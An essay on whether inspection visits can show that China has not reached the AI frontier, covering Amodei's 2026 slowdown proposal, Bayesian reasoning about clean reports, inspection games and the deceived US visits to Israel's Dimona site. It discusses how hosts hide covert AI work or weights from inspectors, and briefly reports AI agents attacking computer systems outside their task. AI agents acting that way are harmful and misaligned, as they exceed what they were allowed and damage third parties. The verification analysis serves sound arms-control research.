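# Whether inspection visits can establish that a rival has not reached a technological frontier

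## What is an inspection visit being asked to show?

An inspection visit is any visit by outsiders to a site to learn what people do there, from a physicist's afternoon in a foreign laboratory to a treaty inspection with seals, cameras and sampling kits. Since the early decades of the Cold War, governments have sent inspectors into reactors, missile plants and biological laboratories, and scientists have toured the institutes of rival states and written up what they saw. Both kinds of visitor have often concluded from what they did not find that the rival has no weapons programme, or has one that lags years behind. Arms control specialists have long argued about how much to trust such conclusions. In 2026 the argument reached artificial intelligence (AI), after the head of a leading American company proposed to slow the industry down by an amount that depends on its lead over China.

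### The lead over China

That proposal came in September from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which had sharply sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety work. The plan has three steps: outside evaluators with permanent access to each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments "while taking seriously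 the challenges of verifying compliance".

The lead over China limits how much democracies can slow their own AI development. Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead". Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, quotes the passage at the head of an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Let L be the number of months the rival needs to reach the point where the leader now stands, and D the number of months of progress the leader gives up. The leader stays in front only while D is smaller than L, so deciding how much to slow down requires knowing L.

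Nobody seems to know how far ahead of China would be far enough. Qian asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. Published figures for the lead ran from six or seven months, in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, to the "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" that President Trump gave reporters, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, have consistently put Chinese models behind. Qian reports that this has not calmed American fears, because people suspect that China holds some advantage the tests do not capture. More tests can't easily settle that suspicion, since outsiders can test only the models they have access to, and a visit looks like the direct way to find out about the rest.

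Some analysts think the exact value of L matters less than Amodei's argument implies. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. The ChinaTalk article argues that Chinese developers learn from each new American model, so they would also slow down somewhat if American companies released models later. If either argument holds, the United States could accept some slowing without knowing L precisely, and perhaps without an agreement with China. Both arguments still depend on outsiders knowing roughly what China has.

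Chinese officials rejected the proposal within days. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The foreign ministry dismissed such calls as "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer (2026) in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan cites, made a more substantial objection, that Amodei concedes slowing down will eventually require China's cooperation, yet asks for curbs on chips, computing power and models in order to widen the American lead. A government has little reason to let inspectors measure its lag if it expects outsiders to then increase it, and it has some reason to stage what the inspectors see. Singer, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the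 Chinese position may change as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI (which the White House now calls "super intelligence") and on a channel through which each side can alert the other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the AI passages of the American and Chinese statements side by side. They match almost word for word, and neither mentions inspections. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, could not establish which incidents would trigger the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In any case, a notification is the sender's own account, which the receiver has to trust.

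The November meeting between Trump and Xi added little in writing. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the AI dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contained one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details. Bessent reported an understanding that humans must take part in any military decision made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that this understanding appeared in no written statement. Neither government has explained how it would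 work in practice or how anyone would check it.

An inspection clause would face resistance in Washington too. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", Trump told reporters in September. He was talking about cooperation on the technology in general, but inspections between rivals are normally mutual, and Chinese visitors would want to see American laboratories. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA before the Shenzhen meeting, thought the modest September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

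### What goes into an AI model

What a visitor could hope to see depends on what it takes to build a model. Developers train a model by running a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, step by step until the model predicts text well or completes tasks correctly. Training needs compute, algorithms, data and people.

Compute is processing power, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. Compute is the most visible of the four inputs because the chips take up buildings and draw a great deal of electricity. But electricity alone is a poor guide to compute. Qian notes that China generates about twice as much as the United States, and that a limited supply of advanced chips and memory holds its developers back.

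Algorithms are the methods by which developers turn compute and data into a capable model. They exist in code and in researchers' heads, so a visitor can miss a decisive one. For pre-training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, Chinese and American laboratories draw largely on the same internet data. Post-training, which teaches the model to carry out tasks, requires specialised data that is harder to get. Qian cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training rose from about 5% to 55%. A visitor who looked only for a large pre-training run would now miss most of the work.

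Inspectors can learn less from headcount than one might expect. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models startled American observers, had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

All this produces the weights, which are a computer file. Anyone with a copy can run the model on a small fraction of the chips that trained it. A country could therefore obtain a frontier model by theft, with no training site for anyone to find. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's proposals include stronger protection against such theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another.

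### Three claims of rising strength

The frontier of a technology is the most advanced capability anyone has reached at a given time, whether or not it is public. Visitors compare what they see with the best work they know of, so if the best work is secret, whether at home or in the host country, their standard of comparison is wrong.

Finding a single model that performs as well as the best would show that China has reached the frontier. To show that China has not reached it, inspectors would have to rule out such a model in every relevant place, including the places they did not enter. Some claims of absence are easy to check. Anyone can establish in a minute that a room contains no reactor, because the room is small and reactors are conspicuous. The task gets harder when there is more space to search and the thing is easier to hide, and an AI model is easy to hide and could be in many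 places.

The size of the space depends on what the visitors claim. Three versions of the claim are common, and people switch between them without noticing.

The site claim is that nothing at this site is at the frontier on the day of the visit. To support it, visitors need access to the whole site and enough skill to recognise what they see. Even this modest claim is hard to apply to an AI laboratory, because its models train in a data centre away from its offices.

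The country claim is that nothing anywhere in the country is at the frontier. To establish this, visitors need to know every site that matters. Inspectors usually start from a declaration, which is the host's list of sites, and the hard part is confirming that the list is complete. For AI, "in the country" has to mean "under the control of the country's organisations, wherever the chips are". Chinese organisations, for example, rent computing power in data centres abroad, and the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on that access in mid-November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

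The capacity claim is that the country could not reach the frontier within a stated time, say twelve months. It implies the country claim, since a country already at the frontier needs no time to reach it. The country claim implies the site claim for every site within the country's borders. The reverse implications do not hold. A delegation that sees three laboratories and reports that the country is behind is making a country claim with evidence about only those three sites.

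The capacity claim is also a forecast, partly about conditions outside the country. The ChinaTalk article estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and that they would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work closely. The staff and chips are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how much the developers can learn from the leader, which an inspector in a Chinese laboratory would have trouble seeing.

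Amodei's argument depends on the capacity claim. If inspectors searched all of China, missed nothing and found no frontier model, they would have shown only that L is greater than zero. To decide how far to slow down, a government would need to know whether L is two months or twenty, and the inspectors would still have to work that out from the chips, methods and people they had seen.

### Who chooses what the visitors see

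Visits differ most in who chooses the place, day, rooms and people. On a guided tour the host chooses all of these, so the visitors see what the host has prepared and talk to the staff the host puts forward. Any visit on these terms is a scripted visit, however friendly the hosts or expert the guests.

A fact-finding delegation has somewhat more freedom than visitors on a tour. Its members bring their own questions and a list of sites they want to see, and they negotiate the itinerary with the host. The host can still refuse a site or send a rehearsed spokesman. But the delegation learns something from a refusal, and a specialist who can ask a working engineer an unexpected question gets evidence that no tour offers. Most visits by foreign researchers to AI laboratories fall somewhere between a tour and a delegation.

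Routine inspection of declared sites takes place under a treaty or a standing agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that checks civilian nuclear programmes, works largely in this way. The host chooses which sites to declare, within its legal obligations, and the agreement sets what inspectors may do there. Within those limits, inspectors decide which items to count, weigh or sample. Routine inspection can give them very good control over a declared site, but it gives them none over sites the host has not declared.

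In a short-notice inspection of a suspect site, the inspectors or the accusing state chooses the place. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The accused state may insist on managed access, which lets it cover equipment or close certain rooms to protect unrelated secrets. The right to inspect anywhere is much less useful if the accuser has no satellite pictures, defector or other lead to suggest where to look.

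Resident inspectors live at or near the site they monitor. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what came out of its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The embedded evaluators described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would be a kind of resident inspector, modelled on bank supervisors. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. Because resident inspectors are always there, the host can't choose which day they see, which makes a staged performance much harder to keep up. The agreement still determines which building they live beside and which doors they may open, and they may learn nothing about a second plant two hundred kilometres away.

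## How much does finding nothing prove?

If visitors report that they saw no frontier programme, their report is evidence that none exists only to the extent that they would have noticed one. They could hardly miss a reactor in a small room, but they would learn little about what an AI company's models can do from an hour's tour of its offices.

Failing to find evidence of something is generally evidence against it, despite the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. As the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in a passage quoted by Econlib, if seeing a sign would make a claim more probable, then failing to see it must make the claim less probable. How much less depends on how reliably the thing produces the sign. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, examined a standard case in a 2009 paper. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms must once have lived, yet palaeontologists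 often have no fossils of them. This lack of fossils is no evidence against common ancestry where nobody has dug, and only slight evidence elsewhere, because few animals leave fossils and people have dug up only a fraction of those.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied an everyday argument from absence of evidence, "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". It works only for people whose sources would have picked up the news. An analyst who argues that a Chinese frontier model would have leaked by now is relying on it.

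### The arithmetic of a clean report

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be the claim that the host has a hidden frontier programme. Then

P(H | nothing found) = P(nothing found | H) × P(H) ÷ P(nothing found)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of a hidden programme before the inspection. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of one after a clean report. The denominator is the total probability of a clean report, whether because the inspectors missed a programme or because none exists. The posterior is therefore the share of all clean reports that come from missed programmes.

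The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence separately from the prior. For a clean report, it is the probability of that report if there is no programme, divided by its probability if there is one. A ratio of 1 means the report provides no evidence, because inspectors were equally likely to write it either way.

Assume that inspectors never raise a false alarm, so an innocent host always gets a clean report. Write p for the prior and q for the detection probability, the chance that the inspection would notice a programme if one existed. The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ (1 − q), and Bayes' rule shrinks to

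posterior = p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq)

If 20 of 100 rivals that look alike from outside hide a programme, the prior for each is 20%. A scripted tour with a 5% chance of detecting a hidden programme would catch one of the 20 on average. The other 99 rivals would get clean reports, though 19 of them hide a programme. A clean report therefore lowers the estimate only from 20% to about 19%.

Inspectors with more freedom can still fail in two ways. They may never go to the right place, or they may go there and not recognise what they see. The detection probability is the chance that they look where the hidden programme is (coverage) multiplied by the chance that they notice it once there (recognition). If coverage is 50% and recognition is 70%, the detection probability is 35%. If 20 of 100 inspected rivals had hidden programmes, inspectors would catch 7 and miss 13, so 13 of the 93 clean reports, or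 14%, would be wrong.

Better inspectors would help less here than wider access. With perfect recognition and the same coverage, the posterior would still be 11%, whereas full coverage at 70% recognition would bring it down to 7%. When coverage and recognition are both 90%, the detection probability is 81% and the posterior is about 4.5%. Lowering the posterior to 1% would require roughly 98% for both coverage and recognition.

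Coverage is easy to overstate, because a host puts a hidden programme where it expects nobody to look. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and estimates that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Inspectors would then know who owns some 95% of the chips, but their coverage would be well short of 95%, since a covert project would run on the missing million if it could. Recognition is also difficult in AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes were, partly because it needs relatively few chips.

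If inspectors wrongly suspect one innocent host in ten, fewer innocent hosts get clean reports, so a clean report is slightly weaker evidence, and the 14% chance that the host has a programme rises to 15%. A clean report also becomes weaker evidence over time. If a host without a programme has a 5% chance of starting one in any given year, the 14% rises to 18% a year later.

### Repeated visits

One tour that finds nothing barely lowers the estimate, but ten such tours would lower it more. If each had an independent 5% chance of detecting the programme, the chance of all ten missing it would be 0.95^10, or about 60%, and the estimate would fall from 20% to 13%.

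But multiplying the chances in this way is valid only if each tour could find what the others missed, and scripted tours seldom can. The host shows every delegation the same rooms and staff, and guides prepare answers to questions that caught them out on earlier tours. A script that hides the programme from the first delegation will also hide it from the tenth, so the estimate stays near 19%. A reader who counts ten clean reports will still think the evidence has grown stronger.

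The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how much this kind of dependence can matter. The aircraft carried two flight recorders, each with a beacon that should have sent out sound pulses underwater. Two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. French investigators later asked a team of search analysts to work out where the wreck probably lay, given all the failed searches. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) puts the chance of a beacon surviving the crash at 80%, and the chance of a passing ship hearing a working beacon at 90%. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If the beacons were so close together that both would survive or both would fail, the chance was only 72%. The team gave the second possibility three times the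 weight of the first, for a combined estimate of 77%.

The wreck of Air France Flight 447 lay on sea floor that ships had already covered thoroughly while listening for its two beacons. Both beacons had probably failed. The search team had doubted them enough to draw a second map of where the wreck might be, which assumed the beacons never worked, and the wreck was in one of that map's high-probability areas. Searchers found it in 2011 after one week. The statistician Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, remarks that they would not have found it if they had treated the area as already cleared.

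Applied to the ten tours, the same three-to-one weighting in favour of dependence gives a posterior of about 18%.

Stone and colleagues made a cruder allowance for the first six days of the air and sea search, when nobody spotted any debris. They assigned a 70% probability that the search had been ineffective for reasons unknown to them. Inspectors could similarly assume, say, a 10% chance that the host learned of the inspection beforehand and moved everything. The 81% inspection would then leave a probability of about 6% rather than 4.5%, and even a perfectly thorough inspection could not lower it below about 2.4%.

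More visits help when they could miss something only for different reasons. A visit to another site, or electricity records that the tour guide did not influence, adds more evidence than an eleventh tour of the same site.

### Choosing sites at random

Inspectors who pick the sites themselves can calculate their chances. Say there are N sites, m of which hold hidden work, and the inspectors visit n of them at random and always recognise what they find. The first hidden site escapes with probability (N − n)/N. Given that, the second escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance of missing all of them is

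(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … with m factors in all.

With one hidden site among 100, the chance of missing it is the share of sites left unvisited, so a 95% chance of detection takes 95 visits. With five hidden sites, 45 visits are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when they decide how many containers of material to measure. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, start from the approximation n = N × (1 − β^(1/m)), where β is the chance of a miss that inspectors will accept. For m = 5 hidden sites among N = 100, the formula gives 46 after rounding up, one more than necessary. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, checked the approximation for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and found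 that exact calculation saves at most three samples in any case that matters for safeguards.

The host, however, chooses m, the number of sites it uses for the hidden work. If it concentrates everything at one site, random visits are nearly useless. Spreading the work over five sites halves the inspectors' task but makes each piece harder to recognise. A state that takes a little material from many containers, for example, can keep every shortfall within the error of the measuring instrument. Lu and colleagues respond by measuring many items roughly and a few precisely. Inspectors of AI sites could similarly combine short visits to many places with long stays at a few.

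If inspectors recognise hidden work only 70% of the time, 45 visits give about an 85% chance of detecting at least one of the five sites, instead of 95%. If only one site has hidden work, even visiting all 100 gives only a 70% chance of detecting it. The formula applies only to sites on the inspectors' list.

The chance that a host is innocent after a clean inspection depends on how likely a hidden programme seemed beforehand, as well as on the probability of detection. People easily confuse the detection probability with the chance of innocence. If an inspection has a 95% chance of detecting a hidden programme, a clean report lowers a prior probability of 20% to about 1%, and one of 80% to 17%.

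### Hosts who respond to the plan

The sampling formula assumes that hidden work stays where it is. A host that learns which 45 sites the inspectors will visit can move its programme to the other 55. Since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency began commissioning studies of the problem, mathematicians have modelled inspection as a game between two players with opposed interests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field and presents the general problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing to cases where the host may arrange the data to look innocent.

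In a simple arms control model from Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, the host gains g by cheating undetected, loses b if caught, and gets nothing either way by complying. On average, cheating is worth g(1 − q) − bq. It is worth less than nothing, and the host complies, when

q > g ÷ (g + b)

To deter a host whose gain equals its penalty, inspectors need a detection probability above 50%. If the gain is nine times the penalty, they need more than 90%. The scripted tour, with a 5% chance of detection, would deter only a host that stood to lose more than 19 times what it could gain. The inspection with an 81% chance of detection deters even a host whose penalty is a quarter of its gain.

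In this model, a host that expects inspections to work is less likely to have a hidden programme, so a strong inspection regime lowers the prior probability of one as well as the posterior. This deterrent effect requires a rule and a penalty for breaking it, and no agreement forbids China from reaching the AI frontier. A host under no such rule may still gain or lose by what it shows visitors, but that case needs a different model.

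#### Why surprise helps

Avenhaus calculates how much surprise helps inspectors at a single plant. A thorough inspection at the end of each year finds any violation for certain, and the inspectors may add one earlier visit. In the simplest case, the earlier visit also never errs. If the host can see when the inspectors come, their best date is the middle of the year. A host that starts cheating in January gets caught at the end of June, and one that waits for the inspectors to leave gets caught at the end of December, so either way the violation lasts six months. If the host cannot tell whether the earlier check has happened, as with some remote monitoring, the inspectors do best to draw its date at random from about the first 63% of the year. The violation then lasts about 4.4 months on average, and the penalty needed to deter it falls in the same proportion. In AI, where published estimates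 of the American lead start at six or seven months, weeks of undetected work make some difference.

Hosts also keep track of how many visits remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models this, building on a game devised by the mathematician Melvin Dresher in which inspectors have fewer visits than there are periods to cover. Both sides do best to randomise while visits remain. Once the inspectors have used their last visit, the host can break the rules without risk of inspection. But if the inspectors can publicly commit to their odds of visiting, the host complies for as long as any visits remain. So inspectors gain from publishing how often they will come while keeping the dates secret.

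In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that fines on the city's trams and buses were bringing in only about half of what the ticket inspectors cost. Avenhaus's model predicts that fines should cover the cost. One reason for the gap, Avenhaus suggests, is that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before any tickets could be checked.

Most of the evidence comes from settings with far less at stake than weapons. Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén (2022), in *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, studied 5,550 inspections of Finnish meat, fish and dairy plants. Severe violations were 2.4 times as common at unannounced visits as at announced ones. The gap was widest for problems that staff can fix in an hour. Poor grades for storage-room hygiene were about nine times as common at unannounced visits, while poor grades for building upkeep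 were about three times as common. The visits were not assigned at random, and inspectors may have been more likely to arrive unannounced at plants they already distrusted.

*Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced accreditation surveys and 11 to announced ones. The trial found no difference in how well the hospitals met the standards. Twenty-three hospitals are too few to rule out a modest effect, and a hospital awaiting accreditation has less to hide than a state with a covert project, but the trial is a reason not to assume that surprise inspections always reveal more.

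Both results make sense if notice mainly helps hosts hide what they can clear away in time. American drug inspections fit this too. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, said in May 2025 that foreign manufacturers often had weeks to prepare for a visit, while American plants faced frequent surprise inspections. It still found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad, so weeks of notice did not let manufacturers hide everything. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had already raised doubts about these visits, partly because inspectors may depend on the inspected firm for translation. An AI developer is well placed to benefit from notice because its staff can move model weights off the premises in an afternoon, though they cannot move a data centre. Nuclear hosts have done much more with time to prepare, as Israel did before American visits to its reactor at Dimona.

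### Is the prior arbitrary?

Nothing in the example justifies starting at 20%. One analyst may begin at 5% and another at 80%, and each can call the other's figure arbitrary. The table repeats the calculation for the three inspections with four different priors.

| Prior | After the scripted tour (5% detection) | After the partial inspection (35%) | After the thorough inspection (81%) |
|---|---|---|---|
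| 5% | 4.8% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 19% | 14% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 49% | 39% | 16% |
| 80% | 79% | 72% | 43% |

The objection is partly right. Finding nothing in the thorough inspection is enough to reassure an analyst who began with a 5% probability that the rival had reached the frontier, but not one who began at 80%. The inspection alone will not settle their disagreement. They can still agree on how strong the evidence is, because the likelihood ratio does not depend on the prior. It is about 1.05 for the tour, 1.5 for the partial inspection and 5.3 for the thorough one.

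Beaumont and Huth (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Networks*, developed a way to handle the disagreement. They tested it on an arms inspection process because such processes come with little or no data. Their method lets each uncertain probability range over an interval instead of fixing it at one number, and their software separates conclusions that hold for every value in the range from those that hold only for some. In the example here, the scripted tour changes the estimate by at most about 1.3 percentage points whatever the prior. The thorough inspection leaves less than a 5% chance of a hidden programme only if the prior was below about 22%.

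Past cases can sometimes narrow the range. To estimate where the Air France wreck lay, Stone and colleagues drew partly on nine earlier accidents in which aircraft had lost control at cruising altitude. Historians could likewise count how many suspected states turned out to have hidden programmes, though that count would tend to be too low because it would leave out undiscovered programmes.

Welsh also warns that Bayes' rule accounts only for the uncertainties the analyst puts in, and that analysts need to notice when the posterior is little more than the prior. This is the case after a scripted tour, so a visitor who returns from one convinced that the host is years behind probably believed much the same before the trip.

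The detection probability deserves at least as much suspicion as the prior, because inspectors tend to estimate their own chances of success and seldom learn of their misses. Stone and colleagues capped their estimate for the listening sensors at 90%, because past searches had shown that manufacturers and operators are usually optimistic. Unlike the prior, however, the detection probability can be partly measured. Governments can hide a mock programme at one of their own sites, send in inspectors who do not know where it is or whether it exists, and count how often the inspectors find it.

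## What can a host conceal when it controls the visit?

The American visits to Israel's nuclear site at Dimona are one of the few cases in which historians can compare what visitors reported with what the host had. Between 1961 and 1969 the United States sent scientists there eight times, and they never found the weapons programme that Israel was running on the site.

The visitors' main question was whether Dimona had a separation plant, also called a reprocessing plant. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium turns a little of the uranium into plutonium, which can form the core of a bomb. The plutonium stays mixed into the spent fuel until a separation plant dissolves the fuel and extracts it chemically, so a country with a reactor but no separation plant cannot make a plutonium bomb. The Americans could therefore accept Dimona as a research centre for as long as they believed it had no such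 plant.

### How Washington learned of Dimona

Israel signed a secret nuclear agreement with France in October 1957 and was digging at Dimona by the end of 1958. American officials heard of the reactor only in the summer of 1960, when an American businessman learned of it from an Israeli oil executive and told the embassy, according to Cohen and Burr's *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (2015). In September the ambassador, Ogden Reid, flew near the site by helicopter and asked what the large construction project was. His Israeli host, a treasury official, improvised and told him it was a textile plant.

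On 2 December 1960 the committee that pooled American agencies' atomic intelligence correctly reported that Israel's Dimona project included a plutonium separation plant. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, know of no other American intelligence report that stated this outright. Later that month David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, told Israel's parliament that Dimona was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science. From 1961 until at least 1967, American estimates treated the decision to build a separation plant as one Israel had not yet made. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, call the disappearance of the earlier finding a mystery, unless only a few officials ever knew of it.

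### "Visit", not "inspection"

John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961 and made an American visit to Dimona a condition of normal relations. Ben-Gurion stalled for weeks. Cohen and Burr, in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, suspect that he exaggerated a domestic quarrel, over which he resigned, partly to gain time. In April, Israel invited the Americans to visit in mid-May. On 20 May two scientists chosen by the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), Ulysses Staebler and Jesse Croach, toured the unfinished site and came home "satisfied that nothing was concealed from them". Kennedy and Ben-Gurion's meeting in New York ten days later had depended on a good report.

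Ben-Gurion told Kennedy that "for the time being" the reactor's only purposes were peaceful. He also mentioned a pilot plant, in three or four years, for separating plutonium, speaking so fast and so low that the American note-taker missed some words. The historian Zaki Shalom, quoted in Geronik (2018), thinks Ben-Gurion said this as a precaution, because he feared a serious crisis if Kennedy ever concluded that Israel had knowingly deceived him.

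The second visit, in September 1962, lasted 40 minutes. Staebler and a colleague, Thomas Haycock, were in Israel to inspect a small American-supplied reactor at Soreq. On the drive back from an outing to the Dead Sea, their host, the physicist Yuval Ne'eman, remarked that they were passing Dimona and offered to call on the director. The director was out, and engineers showed them round. The two men were "not certain whether they were guests of their scientist-host or on an inspection". They could have returned the next morning, but only by delaying their departure by four days. Ne'eman later described the episode as a trick to relieve American pressure for a formal visit.

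In April 1963 Kennedy asked Israel to allow two visits a year, because his officials had worked out that it could otherwise unload the reactor every six months and get the most fuel suitable for weapons-grade plutonium. Ben-Gurion answered with letters about the Arab threat and Israel's need for security guarantees. He was willing to allow periodic visits but did not accept Kennedy's timetable. On 15 June Kennedy wrote again with detailed technical conditions, and warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information. Ben-Gurion resigned before the ambassador could deliver the letter, so his successor, Levi Eshkol, received almost the same text in July. The National Security Archive (2019), which published the correspondence, describes the letter as close to an ultimatum. Eshkol took more than six weeks to reply, then agreed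 in principle to regular visits without promising two a year.

Eshkol agreed to much less than Kennedy had asked for. In late 1964 the State Department tried to set rules for the next visit: at least two days at Dimona, full access to the reactor and its operating records, independent measurements, and a check on the whereabouts of any plutonium. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) reports that Eshkol refused. The Americans had to come as "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors'", on the same footing as before, and Washington did not push back. American officials had long written "inspection" in their own papers but said "visit" to Israelis. The difference mattered because guests cannot demand access.

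Israel controlled nearly every part of the Dimona visits. It set the date five to eight weeks ahead, limited each visit to a single day and supplied the escorts. It permitted no cameras, instruments or samples. At least four of the visits fell on a Saturday, the Jewish sabbath. When the Americans asked in 1965 to start on the Friday afternoon, their escort expected difficulty because too many people would still be at work.

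### What the teams saw

Six annual visits followed from 1964 to 1969, bringing the total to eight, although Cohen and Burr have elsewhere counted nine. Two men went in each of the first two years, and three went in 1964, 1965 and 1966.

The 1965 team consisted of Staebler, Clyde McClelland of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and Floyd Culler of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Their full report survives with a covering letter by Brown (1965), an AEC official who sent it to Congress. They reached the gate shortly after 7:30 on 30 January, and their hosts had them lock their cameras in the car. The printed schedule left out a uranium metal plant and a fuel plant, both shut down or shutting down, and allowed an hour and a half for lunch. The team added both plants and shortened lunch to half an hour. Many of the Israeli staff had prepared long talks about their research, and the Americans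 had to cut some short, "sometimes rather rudely", because their host, the physicist Igal Talmi, did not want the team to stay into the evening.

The inspectors left after ten and a half hours without entering two wings of the laboratory for highly radioactive material, or a room there equipped for turning plutonium compounds into metal. Their hosts described the cell where Israel had once planned a pilot separation plant as a store for air filters, and the inspectors did not look inside. When they asked about a reported order for some 80 tons of foreign uranium concentrate, the foreign ministry ruled the question outside the scope of the visit.

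Much of what the team heard was gloomy. Manes Pratt, the director of Dimona, complained that he had no approved research budget and might have to shut the reactor down, because the government now hoped for a cheap American power and desalination plant instead. Cohen and Burr think the slowdown was real, and that Israel used it to support its story that Dimona was a civilian centre. The team concluded that there was "no near term possibility of a weapons development program" at Dimona, but also that the site had an excellent capability for producing plutonium. It recommended returning at least once a year.

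The 1966 team believed it had seen more. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966), its members reported "complete access" and frank answers. They entered the pilot-plant cell, found filters in it, and judged that the cell, at about 20 by 40 feet, was too small for a significant separation plant. Records showed that Dimona had received 40.96 tonnes of uranium, and the team's tally, based on records and a partial count, came to 40.98 tonnes. According to the operating figures, the reactor had produced only 7.8% of its possible output in the year from March 1965.

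In April 1967 the American team asked to take smears, wipes of surfaces that can pick up traces of plutonium. Their host, the physicist Amos de-Shalit, checked with someone and refused, because the original agreement ruled out sampling. The team also asked whether the French firm Saint-Gobain was designing a separation plant for Israel, and the Israelis denied it. The *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967) nonetheless states, more flatly than any other report in the series, that no separation plant existed or was under construction.

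| Visit | What the team reported | What Israel had by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 1961 | Nothing concealed; a peaceful reactor | A reactor under construction, with a separation plant in the plans |
| 26 September 1962 (40 minutes) | A research reactor, not a production reactor | A reactor still under construction |
| January 1964 (about 11 hours) | No separation plant; a first device two or three years away once Israel decided to build one | A working reactor and a separation plant under construction |
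| 30 January 1965 (10½ hours) | No near-term possibility of a weapons programme | A separation plant close to completion |
| 2 April 1966 (10¾ hours) | No evidence of weapons work; deception possible but unlikely | A separation plant finished and starting up |
| 22 April 1967 | No separation plant in existence or under construction | Plutonium for the devices it assembled some weeks later |

### Documents and later testimony

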